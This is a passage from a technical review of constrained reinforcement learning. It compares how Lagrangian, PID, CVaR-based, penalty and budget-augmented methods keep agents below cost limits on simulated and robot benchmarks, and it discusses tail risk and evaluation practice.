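| PointGoal | 37.9 (23.8) | 23.3 (19.3) | 22.5 (9.4) | 21.8 (6.1) |
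| RacecarCircle | 5.0 (25.9) | 20.2 (29.5) | 31.7 (30.9) | 33.3 (8.1) |
| PointPush | 20.2 (4.5) | 25.3 (1.0) | 18.2 (0.6) | 22.8 (1.0) |

C3PO and C-TRPO each stayed within the limit on six tasks, compared with five for PID and four for PPO-Lagrangian. On those six tasks, C3PO finished between 5 and 24 below the limit, much further than the theory predicts. Training may have ended before cost reached the limit. Noise could also explain the gap, because the permitted increase in cost is so small near the limit that even a slight overestimate of an update's cost triggers the penalty.

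These margins sometimes reduce reward a lot. On HalfCheetah, C3PO earned 19% less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, which also met the limit. But on Hopper and PointPush, C3PO earned the most reward of the four methods and still met the limit, which fits the argument for approaching the limit gradually. Its worst result was on CarButton, where the average final cost was more than twice the limit. Because C3PO uses a finite penalty, it can continue training after a violation, but nothing guarantees that it will return to the permitted region.

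## Tightened limits and tail-risk constraints

The simplest way to keep an agent off the cost limit is to train it against a lower one. If the designer replaces d with d − κ, for some positive κ, any method that would settle at the limit settles κ below d instead. In the two-speed example with κ = 6, PID control and dual ascent with enough damping both settle at 19 instead of 25. CRPO settles at 19 plus its tolerance, and a log barrier settles below 19 by its own small margin.

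Tightening the limit can make oscillation harmless, although it does not damp the swings. The dual ascent run that swung between 20 and 30 would swing between 14 and 24. Every policy in the run would satisfy the original limit, so training could stop at any point.

### Zero-violation theorems

Many convergence theorems allow the final policy to exceed the cost limit by a small error ε. If the algorithm targets a cost that is lower than the limit by a margin κ of at least ε, the same theorems imply that the final policy stays within the limit. Longer training reduces ε, so κ can shrink as the amount of data grows.

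Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, make κ proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of samples. They prove that on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough for a policy with zero expected violation and a reward within ε of the best permitted policy's. The theorem assumes that:

- The problem has finitely many states and actions.
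- A simulator can return a random next state for any state and action that the algorithm chooses.
- Some policy satisfies every constraint by at least a known amount φ, and κ is at most half of φ.

With rewards scaled so that the maximum is 1, tightening lowers the best achievable reward by at most κ/φ. In the two-speed example, the policy that always acts slow has a cost 25 below the limit, so φ is 25. Replacing a fraction 6/25 of the optimal policy's fast steps with slow ones lowers cost by 6 and loses 24% of the reward.

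Bai and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small queue with two constraints, averaging over 200 runs. With a positive κ, both constraints held by a clear margin, and the reward was similar to the reward with κ = 0. However, the theorem's guarantee is also an average over training runs, so one run can produce a policy that violates the limit if others stay far enough below it. A follow-up, *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), applies the same tightening to natural policy gradient methods.

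The Triple-Q algorithm, which needs no simulator, tightens the constraint by an amount κ proportional to K^(−0.2), where K is the number of episodes (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021, *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*). Halving κ therefore takes 32 times as many episodes. The guarantee applies only once κ is at most half of the available slack. With the paper's constants, that would take more than 10⁶⁰ episodes in the two-speed example. These are worst-case constants, but they make the theorem unhelpful for choosing κ in practice. The theorem's "zero violation" is also a signed total over all training episodes, so safe episodes can offset violations in others, which is the error cancellation that Müller and colleagues criticize.

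### The price of a 5% violation rate

Neither theorem limits the cost of individual episodes. Suppose the designer of the two-speed agent wants at most about 5% of episodes to cost more than 25. At an average cost of 19, the binomial distribution has a standard deviation of 3.9, and 5.3% of episodes exceed 25. Lowering the average to 18.9 reduces the rate to 5%. The designer therefore needs a κ of about 6, which reduces the reward by roughly a quarter.

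A budget-aware agent, as in Sauté RL, avoids this loss because its number of fast steps does not vary by chance.

### Conditional value at risk

A designer can also constrain the worst episodes directly. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of an agent that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, but its CVaR at the 10% level is 100.

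A CVaR limit also restricts how often episodes exceed the cost limit. If at least 10% of episodes had costs above 25, every episode in the worst tenth would exceed 25, and so would their average. An agent whose 10% CVaR is at most 25 therefore exceeds 25 in fewer than 10% of episodes. If only the average cost is limited to 25, the 10% CVaR can be as high as 250.

The optimal two-speed policy has a 10% CVaR of about 33. To reduce the CVaR to 25, the agent must lower its average cost to about 18, and about 3% of its episodes then exceed the limit. The budget-aware agent already meets the CVaR limit, because all its episodes cost exactly 25.

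### Worst-case soft actor-critic

The best-known CVaR method in this field is worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC). Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) motivate it with a two-step version of the two-speed problem and a cost limit of 1.95. A policy that acts fast 90% of the time has an average cost of 1.8, but 81% of its episodes exceed the limit.

WCSAC changes the cost estimate in soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier:

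1. One network estimates the mean Q of future cost for each state and action, and another estimates its variance V.
2. Assuming that future cost has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the algorithm computes CVaR as Q + k√V. The factor k is about 0.2 for α = 0.9, 0.8 for α = 0.5 and 1.75 for α = 0.1.
3. The policy maximizes estimated reward minus λ times this CVaR, plus the usual bonus for random actions.
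4. The multiplier λ rises when the estimated CVaR is above the limit and falls when it is below.

The last step is dual ascent, so WCSAC adds no protection against oscillation. However, if the CVaR limit binds and the estimates are exact, average cost settles k√V below the limit. This is equivalent to tightening the limit by a κ that depends on how much the policy's cost varies. The agent can therefore regain some reward by making its cost vary less, which a fixed κ does not encourage.

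WCSAC limits the CVaR of discounted future cost from every state it visits, not the CVaR of a whole episode's cost, so it has to rescale the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 15 per 1,000-step episode becomes 1.5. The conversion assumes that cost accumulates evenly, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly correct. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) instead puts the CVaR limit on the undiscounted cost of the episode.

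### Violation rates and lost reward

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on a navigation task with one fixed hazard and a limit of 15. They ran 300 test episodes per method, spread over three training runs. The last column below is the highest violation rate consistent with the published averages:

| Method | Average cost | 10% CVaR | Average reward | Violation rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 | 11% |
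| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 | 16% |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 | 10% |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 | 9% |

SAC-Lagrangian's average cost ended almost at the limit, even though at least 89% of its episodes complied, because nearly all the cost came from a few very bad episodes. According to Yang and colleagues, WCSAC with α = 0.9 exceeded the limit about as often but had extreme costs much less often, so its main benefit was less severe violations.

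The CVaR constraint cannot explain all of these margins. At α = 0.9 it is almost the same as a limit on average cost, but the agent still finished 10.8 below the limit. With only three training runs per method, chance may have contributed.

The Gaussian assumption can also hide danger. For the agent with ten episodes of cost 100, the standard deviation is 30, so the Gaussian formula gives a 10% CVaR of about 63 instead of 100. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, therefore added a version that learns the quantiles of the cost distribution. They compared the versions on two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25 and ten training runs each. At α = 1, the constraint is on average cost:

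| Task | Version | Average cost | 50% CVaR | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | Quantile, α = 1 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 15.5 |
| PointGoal | Quantile, α = 0.5 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal | Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 19.5 |
| CarButton | Quantile, α = 1 | 24.0 | 32.3 | 1.4 |
| CarButton | Quantile, α = 0.5 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| CarButton | Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 58.5 | 63.0 | 7.1 |

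With accurate quantiles, the tail constraint left a real margin below the cost limit, but it reduced reward by 40% on PointGoal and by more than half on CarButton. The Gaussian version exceeded even the limit on average cost. Its multiplier soon fell to a small value, apparently because the algorithm wrongly classified the policy as safe.

### Successors to WCSAC

A cautious agent may never discover a safe way to do its task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a maze with a short, risky path and a long, safe one. WCSAC took neither path, probably because it overestimated the cost of the long one. The paper's method, ORAC, found the safe path. It collects data with a separate policy that uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost wherever several estimators disagree.

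Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, update the multiplier λ using the CVaR of observed costs from recent episodes instead of network estimates. On the Ant velocity task, their agent had an average cost of 3.6 and a reward of 3,104, compared with 10.6 and 2,846 for WCSAC. On HalfCheetah, both methods had zero cost and almost equal rewards. These costs were all far below the limit of 25 used on both tasks.

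Another approach combines a CVaR limit with a state that includes information about past cost. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), such an agent had costs similar to WCSAC's in most environments and scored higher. But the comparison used α = 0.9 for WCSAC, so it barely tested tail control.

### Tasks where a margin is not enough

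Tetteh and Fleming tested whether ordinary Lagrangian methods can control tail costs when trained against a lower limit. They tried training limits of 25, 10 and 5, with one run each, and required a 10% CVaR of at most 25. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian with a training limit of 10 reached a CVaR of zero and earned a reward of 1,693. Tetteh and Fleming's own variant of ORAC also reached a CVaR of zero but earned 2,868, so SAC-Lagrangian gave up more reward than was needed to reach that CVaR. PPO-Lagrangian met the requirement on Hopper with a training limit of 5 but failed on HalfCheetah at all three limits.

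They also retested Gaussian WCSAC with α = 0.1 and a fixed multiplier. Its 10% CVaR was zero on HalfCheetah and 4.5 on Ant, but 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper. On Ant its reward was −683, so it was safe without doing the task. Because the multiplier was fixed, these results are better evidence about the Gaussian estimate than about the full algorithm.

Navigation was much harder. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming measured 17 agents, most trained with stronger or tail-aware constraints, including versions with a Sauté-style budget in the state. None had a 10% CVaR within the limit. As the penalties increased, reward fell toward zero while CVaR stayed above about 130. Hazards may occupy places the robot has to cross. Sootla and colleagues had better results with Sauté, but only with a fixed hazard.

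An agent can have a large margin or a low violation rate and still have high costs in its worst episodes. On PointPush1, SAC-Lagrangian's average cost was 8, which is 17 below the limit, but its 10% CVaR was 76. In a single run on PointGoal1 with two hazards, only 6% of episodes exceeded the limit, but the CVaR was 116.

### Choosing κ

The right κ depends first on what the designer wants to guarantee. If only the average has to stay within the limit, κ needs to cover errors in the cost estimate and any remaining oscillation. In the two-speed example with 30-episode estimates, a κ of 1.3 gives roughly 95% confidence. With the same batch size, the agent that incurs a cost of 100 in every tenth episode would need a κ of about 9. Using four times as many episodes halves the part of κ that covers estimation error.

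If individual episodes have to comply, κ must also cover the variation in cost between episodes, which larger batches do not reduce. The two-speed agent needs a margin of about 1.5 standard deviations for a 5% violation rate, but this figure assumes binomially distributed costs. If the designer knows only that costs are non-negative whole numbers, the average must be 1.3 or less to guarantee that at most 5% of episodes exceed 25. A designer who has already trained an agent can choose κ from its measured episode costs, but should test again after retraining because the new policy's costs may have a different spread.

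A small margin κ loses roughly λ*κ in reward, since λ* is the slope of the return–cost frontier at the limit. The multiplier therefore provides an estimate of this loss if it is stable at the end of training. For a larger κ the estimate is often too low, because the frontier tends to steepen as cost falls. When the required κ would use up most of the limit, as in the navigation tasks, reducing the spread in cost is more promising than lowering the average further. Including the remaining budget in the agent's state can do this, but only if the agent has a safe way to finish the episode when little budget is left.

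## Comparisons of the methods on common benchmarks

Most of the experiments so far come from teams that were introducing their own method and had good reason to tune it carefully. Other studies run several existing methods with the same code, tasks and cost limit. The remedies have a more mixed record in these studies, and the results often conflict from one study to another.

### Training costs in OmniSafe

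The *Case Study* from OmniSafe, the library that Spoor and colleagues used, compares four methods: PPO-Lagrangian, PID control, a PPO version of Sauté, and constrained update projection (CUP). CUP improves reward first and then projects the new policy back toward policies that meet the cost limit. Each method trained on four tasks for 10 million steps, with five random seeds.

The developers compared the methods by their largest cost violations and by how often costs stayed below the limit, across all training episodes. PPO-Lagrangian had the largest violations, which the developers blame on the difficulty of choosing a starting value and learning rate for λ. PID control greatly reduced the largest violations. Sauté's largest violations were smaller, and its costs stayed below the limit more often.

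This supports the claim that PID control damps the oscillations, but it gives little evidence of where the trained agents end up relative to the cost limit, because the distributions mix the first, untrained policies with the last ones. A method that reaches the limit quickly and stays on it can look safer than one that takes longer and finishes well below it.

The developers also removed data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which can hide the worst episodes. Suppose 98 episodes have a cost of 10 each and two have a cost of 1,000 each. The average is about 30, which is over the limit of 25. The filter removes the two worst episodes because they are above its cutoff of about 446, and the average drops to 10.

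A second comparison in the case study includes P3O (penalized PPO), which subtracts κ max(0, J_C − d) from PPO's objective, where κ is fixed. In the two-speed example, the best expected cost is exactly 25 for any κ above 1, so in theory P3O leaves no margin below the limit. The developers found that P3O earned slightly less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, but a smaller share of its training episodes exceeded the limit.

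### Final costs in OmniSafe

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives the reward and cost of agents after 10 million training steps on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It has no results for IPO or CRPO. The table below covers four of the tasks. In the table, "near" means that the cost is within 5 of the limit of 25.

| Task | Method | Final cost | Reward | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | PPO-Lagrangian | 12.1 ± 6.6 | 3,262 ± 80 | below |
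| Ant velocity | PID | 14.3 ± 7.4 | 3,213 ± 147 | below |
| Ant velocity | CUP | 18.3 ± 17.1 | 3,216 ± 347 | below |
| Ant velocity | P3O | 20.7 ± 10.2 | 2,637 ± 181 | near |
| Ant velocity | Sauté | 16.8 ± 0.9 | 2,979 ± 94 | below |
| Hopper velocity | PPO-Lagrangian | 14.0 ± 19.3 | 962 ± 753 | below |
| Hopper velocity | PID | 9.0 ± 4.3 | 1,713 ± 10 | below |
| Hopper velocity | CUP | 7.5 ± 5.5 | 1,716 ± 6 | below |
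| Hopper velocity | P3O | 16.3 ± 11.4 | 1,232 ± 465 | below |
| Hopper velocity | Sauté | 17.9 ± 1.3 | 1,651 ± 153 | below |
| CarGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 21.7 ± 32.1 | 13.3 ± 9.3 | near |
| CarGoal1 | PID | 30.7 ± 7.5 | 10.6 ± 2.5 | above |
| CarGoal1 | CUP | 36.1 ± 89.6 | 6.1 ± 7.0 | above |
| CarGoal1 | P3O | 50.6 ± 99.2 | −1.1 ± 6.9 | above |
| CarGoal1 | Sauté | 21.7 ± 29.1 | 7.1 ± 5.4 | near |
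| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 25.8 ± 35.0 | 13.0 ± 7.0 | near |
| PointGoal1 | PID | 25.7 ± 7.8 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | near |
| PointGoal1 | CUP | 19.0 ± 20.1 | 14.4 ± 6.7 | below |
| PointGoal1 | P3O | 31.1 ± 80.0 | 1.6 ± 3.0 | above |
| PointGoal1 | Sauté | 20.0 ± 21.9 | 7.1 ± 5.9 | near |

Sauté's average cost exceeded the limit on two of the 14 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's and PID's on six each, CUP's on seven and P3O's on ten. P3O did worst here, although it had seemed more conservative than PPO-Lagrangian in the case study. A few episodes with very high costs could explain the difference, because the case study's filter would have removed them.

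Sauté's cost finished 6 to 9 below the limit on five of the six velocity tasks. This margin is expected, since Sauté constrains every episode, but on Ant it also earned 9% less reward than PPO-Lagrangian. The margins of PPO-Lagrangian and PID are harder to explain, since both should settle at the limit. Perhaps λ was still too high when training stopped, or the agents acted less randomly in the tests than in training.

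These margins also depend on who runs the experiment. For PPO-Lagrangian on Ant with a limit of 25, the final cost was 12.1 in OmniSafe's table, while Lu and colleagues measured 20.0, Belouadah and colleagues 24.3, and Milosevic and colleagues 28.9. This spread is about twice the range across the five methods in OmniSafe's Ant results.

### Spreads, failed runs and failed tasks

The ± figures in OmniSafe's table probably do not measure the same thing for every method. P3O's cost on PointGoal2 was 65.8 ± 195.8. Five non-negative run averages cannot have a standard deviation three times their mean, so this spread must include differences between episodes. PID's cost on CarGoal2 was 23.5 ± 1.2. That looks more like a spread between run averages, because the layout changes every episode, which normally makes episode costs vary far more. PID's small spreads are therefore weak evidence that its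 agents behave consistently.

An average can also be far from the result of any single agent. On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian earned 962 ± 753. Results split evenly between 1,715 and 209 would have this mean and standard deviation. PID and CUP both earned about 1,715, so PPO-Lagrangian may have learned to hop as well as they did in some runs and failed in others.

An agent may have a low cost only because it is not attempting the task. On PointButton2, Sauté's average cost was 12.0, less than half the limit, but its reward was −1.4, compared with 25.9 for unconstrained PPO. Its reward was negative on all four Button tasks. But on Ant, Sauté earned most of the reward that the other methods did, so its margin below the cost limit is more meaningful there.

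The test procedure can also make a method's cost look safe. OmniSafe includes a method that ends an episode early when the cost reaches the limit. On CarButton1, its cost was 25.00 ± 0.00, so every episode apparently reached the limit, and only the forced stop kept the cost from rising further. A real robot would need something outside the policy to stop it.

### A walking robot with a limit of zero

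Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, tested IPO and CRPO, which are missing from OmniSafe's table. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal C, to follow speed commands on flat ground while keeping every joint below 6 radians per second. They wanted no violations, so they set the limit to zero for P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. (FOCOPS solves the constrained problem over all possible policies and then fits the network to the solution.) They gave IPO and CRPO small positive limits because these two methods need some room below the limit.

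For P3O, the team also tried a normalized version, N-P3O, which rescales the estimated effects of each action on reward and cost to comparable sizes. Their version of IPO uses the same rescaling. The final results of the best runs were:

| Method | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 25.0 | 533 |
| N-P3O | 24.1 | 0.49 |
| P3O | 24.1 | 0.96 |
| CRPO | 22.3 | 0.96 |
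| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.7 | 0.99 |
| IPO, normalized | 24.7 | 1.33 |
| FOCOPS | 22.7 | 15.8 |

All the constrained methods removed at least 97% of the violations, and all but FOCOPS removed more than 99%. But the true limit is zero, so a single violation puts an episode over it. N-P3O averaged 0.49 violations per episode, so at most 49% of its episodes contained at least one violation. If the published spread of 0.88 is a standard deviation across episodes, at least 24% did. By the same calculation, at least a third of episodes contained a violation under each of the other constrained methods.

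The tuning records are more informative than the final ranking because they show that choosing runs by violations alone would have selected failed policies. Lee and colleagues tried five settings for every method except N-P3O, which needed only one. PPO-Lagrangian's first setting produced the fewest violations in the study, 0.02 per episode, but its reward was only 1.7. A robot that hardly moves or falls over immediately has little opportunity to exceed a joint speed limit. Four of the five FOCOPS settings failed in the same way.

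Dual ascent works especially poorly with a cost limit of zero. Cost is never negative, so λ can rise but never fall, and an agent that trains for long enough becomes too cautious. A fixed weight on cost was also hard to choose. With one value, the robot walked well but had 4.4 violations per episode, and with a somewhat higher value, it failed at the task.

CRPO behaved much as expected from its update rule. Lowering its threshold from 0.2 to 0.01 in four steps reduced violations at every step, from 7.4 to 0.96 per episode, and reduced reward from 25.0 to 22.3.

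The definition of cost also affected the results. With N-P3O, a cost of 1 for each violating step led to 0.53 violations per episode. A cost equal to the square of the excess speed led to 2.77 violations per episode, but the average excess speed was 37% smaller.

For the hardware test, the team used N-P3O to train a rough-terrain policy for a robot with wheels on its legs, and compared it with a policy trained by ordinary PPO with penalties in the reward. The robot drove over a block 20 cm high. With N-P3O, it slowed down before stepping off, and its joints briefly exceeded the speed limit twice while torque stayed within bounds. With PPO, it sped up before the drop and violated the limits much more. The test is good evidence for training with constraints, but it doesn't show which constrained method is best, because only N-P3O ran on the robot. The conference version of the study, *Exploring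 Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), extends the comparison to three robot models.

### A humanoid with an energy allowance

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, compared four of the same methods on BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall. The robot had to walk at 0.1 meters per second and use at most 60 joules in a 24-second episode, or about 2.5 watts. Ordinary PPO used about 100 joules. A second constraint required the left and right legs to move symmetrically. Each method had ten training runs:

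- PPO-Lagrangian settled at about 60 joules and rarely fell. It reached a similar level with learning rates for λ of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, after some early fluctuation.
- P3O met both constraints but took longer.
- IPO exceeded the energy limit with a weak barrier. With a barrier ten times as strong it met the limit, but its episodes became shorter.
- CRPO met the constraints but converged unstably, probably because it kept switching between reward and cost.

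(The printed formula for IPO takes the logarithm of J_C − d, which is undefined for any policy within the limit. This is probably a misprint for d − J_C.)

Huang and colleagues therefore chose PPO-Lagrangian, the method with the oscillating multiplier, whereas Lee and colleagues had chosen N-P3O. The difference may be due to the cost limits, because λ can fall again under a limit of 60 joules whenever the robot uses less than that, but λ cannot fall when the limit is zero. The humanoid result also matches the theory of binding constraints, since PPO-Lagrangian ended at the limit rather than below it.

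An agent trained to operate at the cost limit can exceed it when its environment changes. Huang and colleagues moved their PPO-Lagrangian agents to a different simulator, Gazebo. At 0.1 meters per second, power use stayed within the limit. At 0.15 it was 2.97 watts, above the limit of 2.9, and at 0.2 it was 3.51, above the limit of 3.3. The real robot happened to use less power than the simulated one, averaging 1.7 watts at the lowest speed setting. PPO used 3.9 watts on the same robot. The other constrained methods were not tested on hardware.

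### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to find, pick up and fetch objects in simulated homes. Each unsafe event, such as a collision in a narrow corner or damage to fragile items near the target, adds 1 to the cost.

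Their main method is plain dual ascent with PPO, and they also tested PID control and an augmented Lagrangian. They set the limit at 20% of the cost of FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for task success. This gives a limit of about 2.3 for finding objects and, judging by FLaRe's test costs, roughly 1.4 for picking up and 8.7 for fetching. The test costs were as follows, with success rates in brackets:

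| Method | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 12.4 (82%) | 7.1 (91%) | 43.4 (61%) |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 4.8 (75%) | 7.5 (92%) | 18.2 (45%) |
| Dual ascent | 1.9 (87%) | 0.4 (93%) | 8.1 (64%) |
| PID | 1.6 (86%) | 2.3 (86%) | 8.3 (64%) |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 3.3 (85%) | 1.7 (93%) | 8.0 (67%) |

Only dual ascent kept cost within the approximate limit on all three tasks, so the two remedies for oscillation brought no clear benefit. However, the three Lagrangian methods differ little, and the figures include no measure of spread. Zhang and colleagues also report that dual ascent cut cost by 83.58% compared with FLaRe. That percentage is based on the summed costs of the three tasks, so fetching dominates it. The reductions on the individual tasks average 87%.

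The high success rates show that the agent did not stay safe simply by doing nothing. When the team also gave the models instructions they could hardly ever complete, FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.7. The dual ascent agent's average cost was 2.2, because it usually explored for a while and then stopped.

Dual ascent also removed the worst episodes, although it constrains only the average cost. In the test set that the team plotted, no episode had a cost above 10, and the largest cost was about 1/35 of FLaRe's largest. That set is very unlikely to be the fetching task, because the average cost there was about 8.

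As with the humanoid, compliance was fragile. When the team changed the colors, lighting or materials in the simulated homes, the average cost of finding objects rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the limit every time. New colors raised the cost of fetching to 15.3. The team then ran a pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot and observed that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but gave no cost figures for this test.

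*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that SafeVLA's multipliers oscillate, that the method is sensitive to settings, and that it constrains only expected cost. The limitation to expected cost applies to any CMDP method. SafeVLA's training curves for finding objects give little support to the claim about oscillation, since cost fell below the limit within about a million steps and stayed there. *ShieldVLA* instead learns to estimate which states are still safe and uses that estimate to decide when the agent may train for reward.

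### Tuning and scoring

Unequal tuning weakens most of these comparisons. A shared library makes studies easier to reproduce, but it also spreads its default settings across them. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, adapts all its baselines from OmniSafe, including PID, IPO, P3O and CUP. If a default suits a method badly, as the very small PID gains in Spoor and colleagues' tests probably did, the method may look weak in several studies for the same reason.

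In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) run the simulator on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster and fairer tuning practical. They varied the settings of every method, including PPO-Lagrangian, PID, Sauté, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO, and trained each one for 500 million steps with ten seeds. No method was best across the eight tasks, and learning safe behavior from camera images remained largely unsolved.

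Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25, and the safe method with the most reward wins the task. An agent with a cost of 24.9 therefore beats one with a cost of 15 if it earns slightly more reward. This is a fair test of how well a method solves a CMDP, but it gives no credit for staying well below the limit and favors agents just under it.

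A margin in units of cost is also hard to compare between benchmarks, because they set their limits differently. SafeVLA derives its limit from another method's cost. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of tasks based on the video game Doom, sets its limits by experiment so that the tasks are difficult but leave some room for error. Staying 5 below the limit may therefore take great care on one task and almost none on another.

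Other studies report how often agents break the limit during training. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which covers industrial planning problems, plots the average number of violations per round of training for eight algorithms. In *SteinGate* (2026), Lagrangian agents stayed above the limit, and PPO versions of Sauté and its follow-up Simmer had smaller but still frequent violations. Sauté's violations there don't necessarily contradict its good final results in OmniSafe, because an agent can cross the limit often while it learns and still finish below it.

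More training runs make an average more precise, but a designer can't judge from an average how bad a single run can be. If one run in ten fails, a study with five runs has a 59% chance of having no failures, and one with ten runs has a 35% chance. Studies could list the final cost of every run.

They could also report the episode violation rate without running new experiments. The average cost alone is a poor guide to this rate, as the training costs in *Saute RL* showed. With 128 test episodes and a true violation rate of 45%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish an agent that exceeds the cost limit in nearly half its episodes from one that rarely does.
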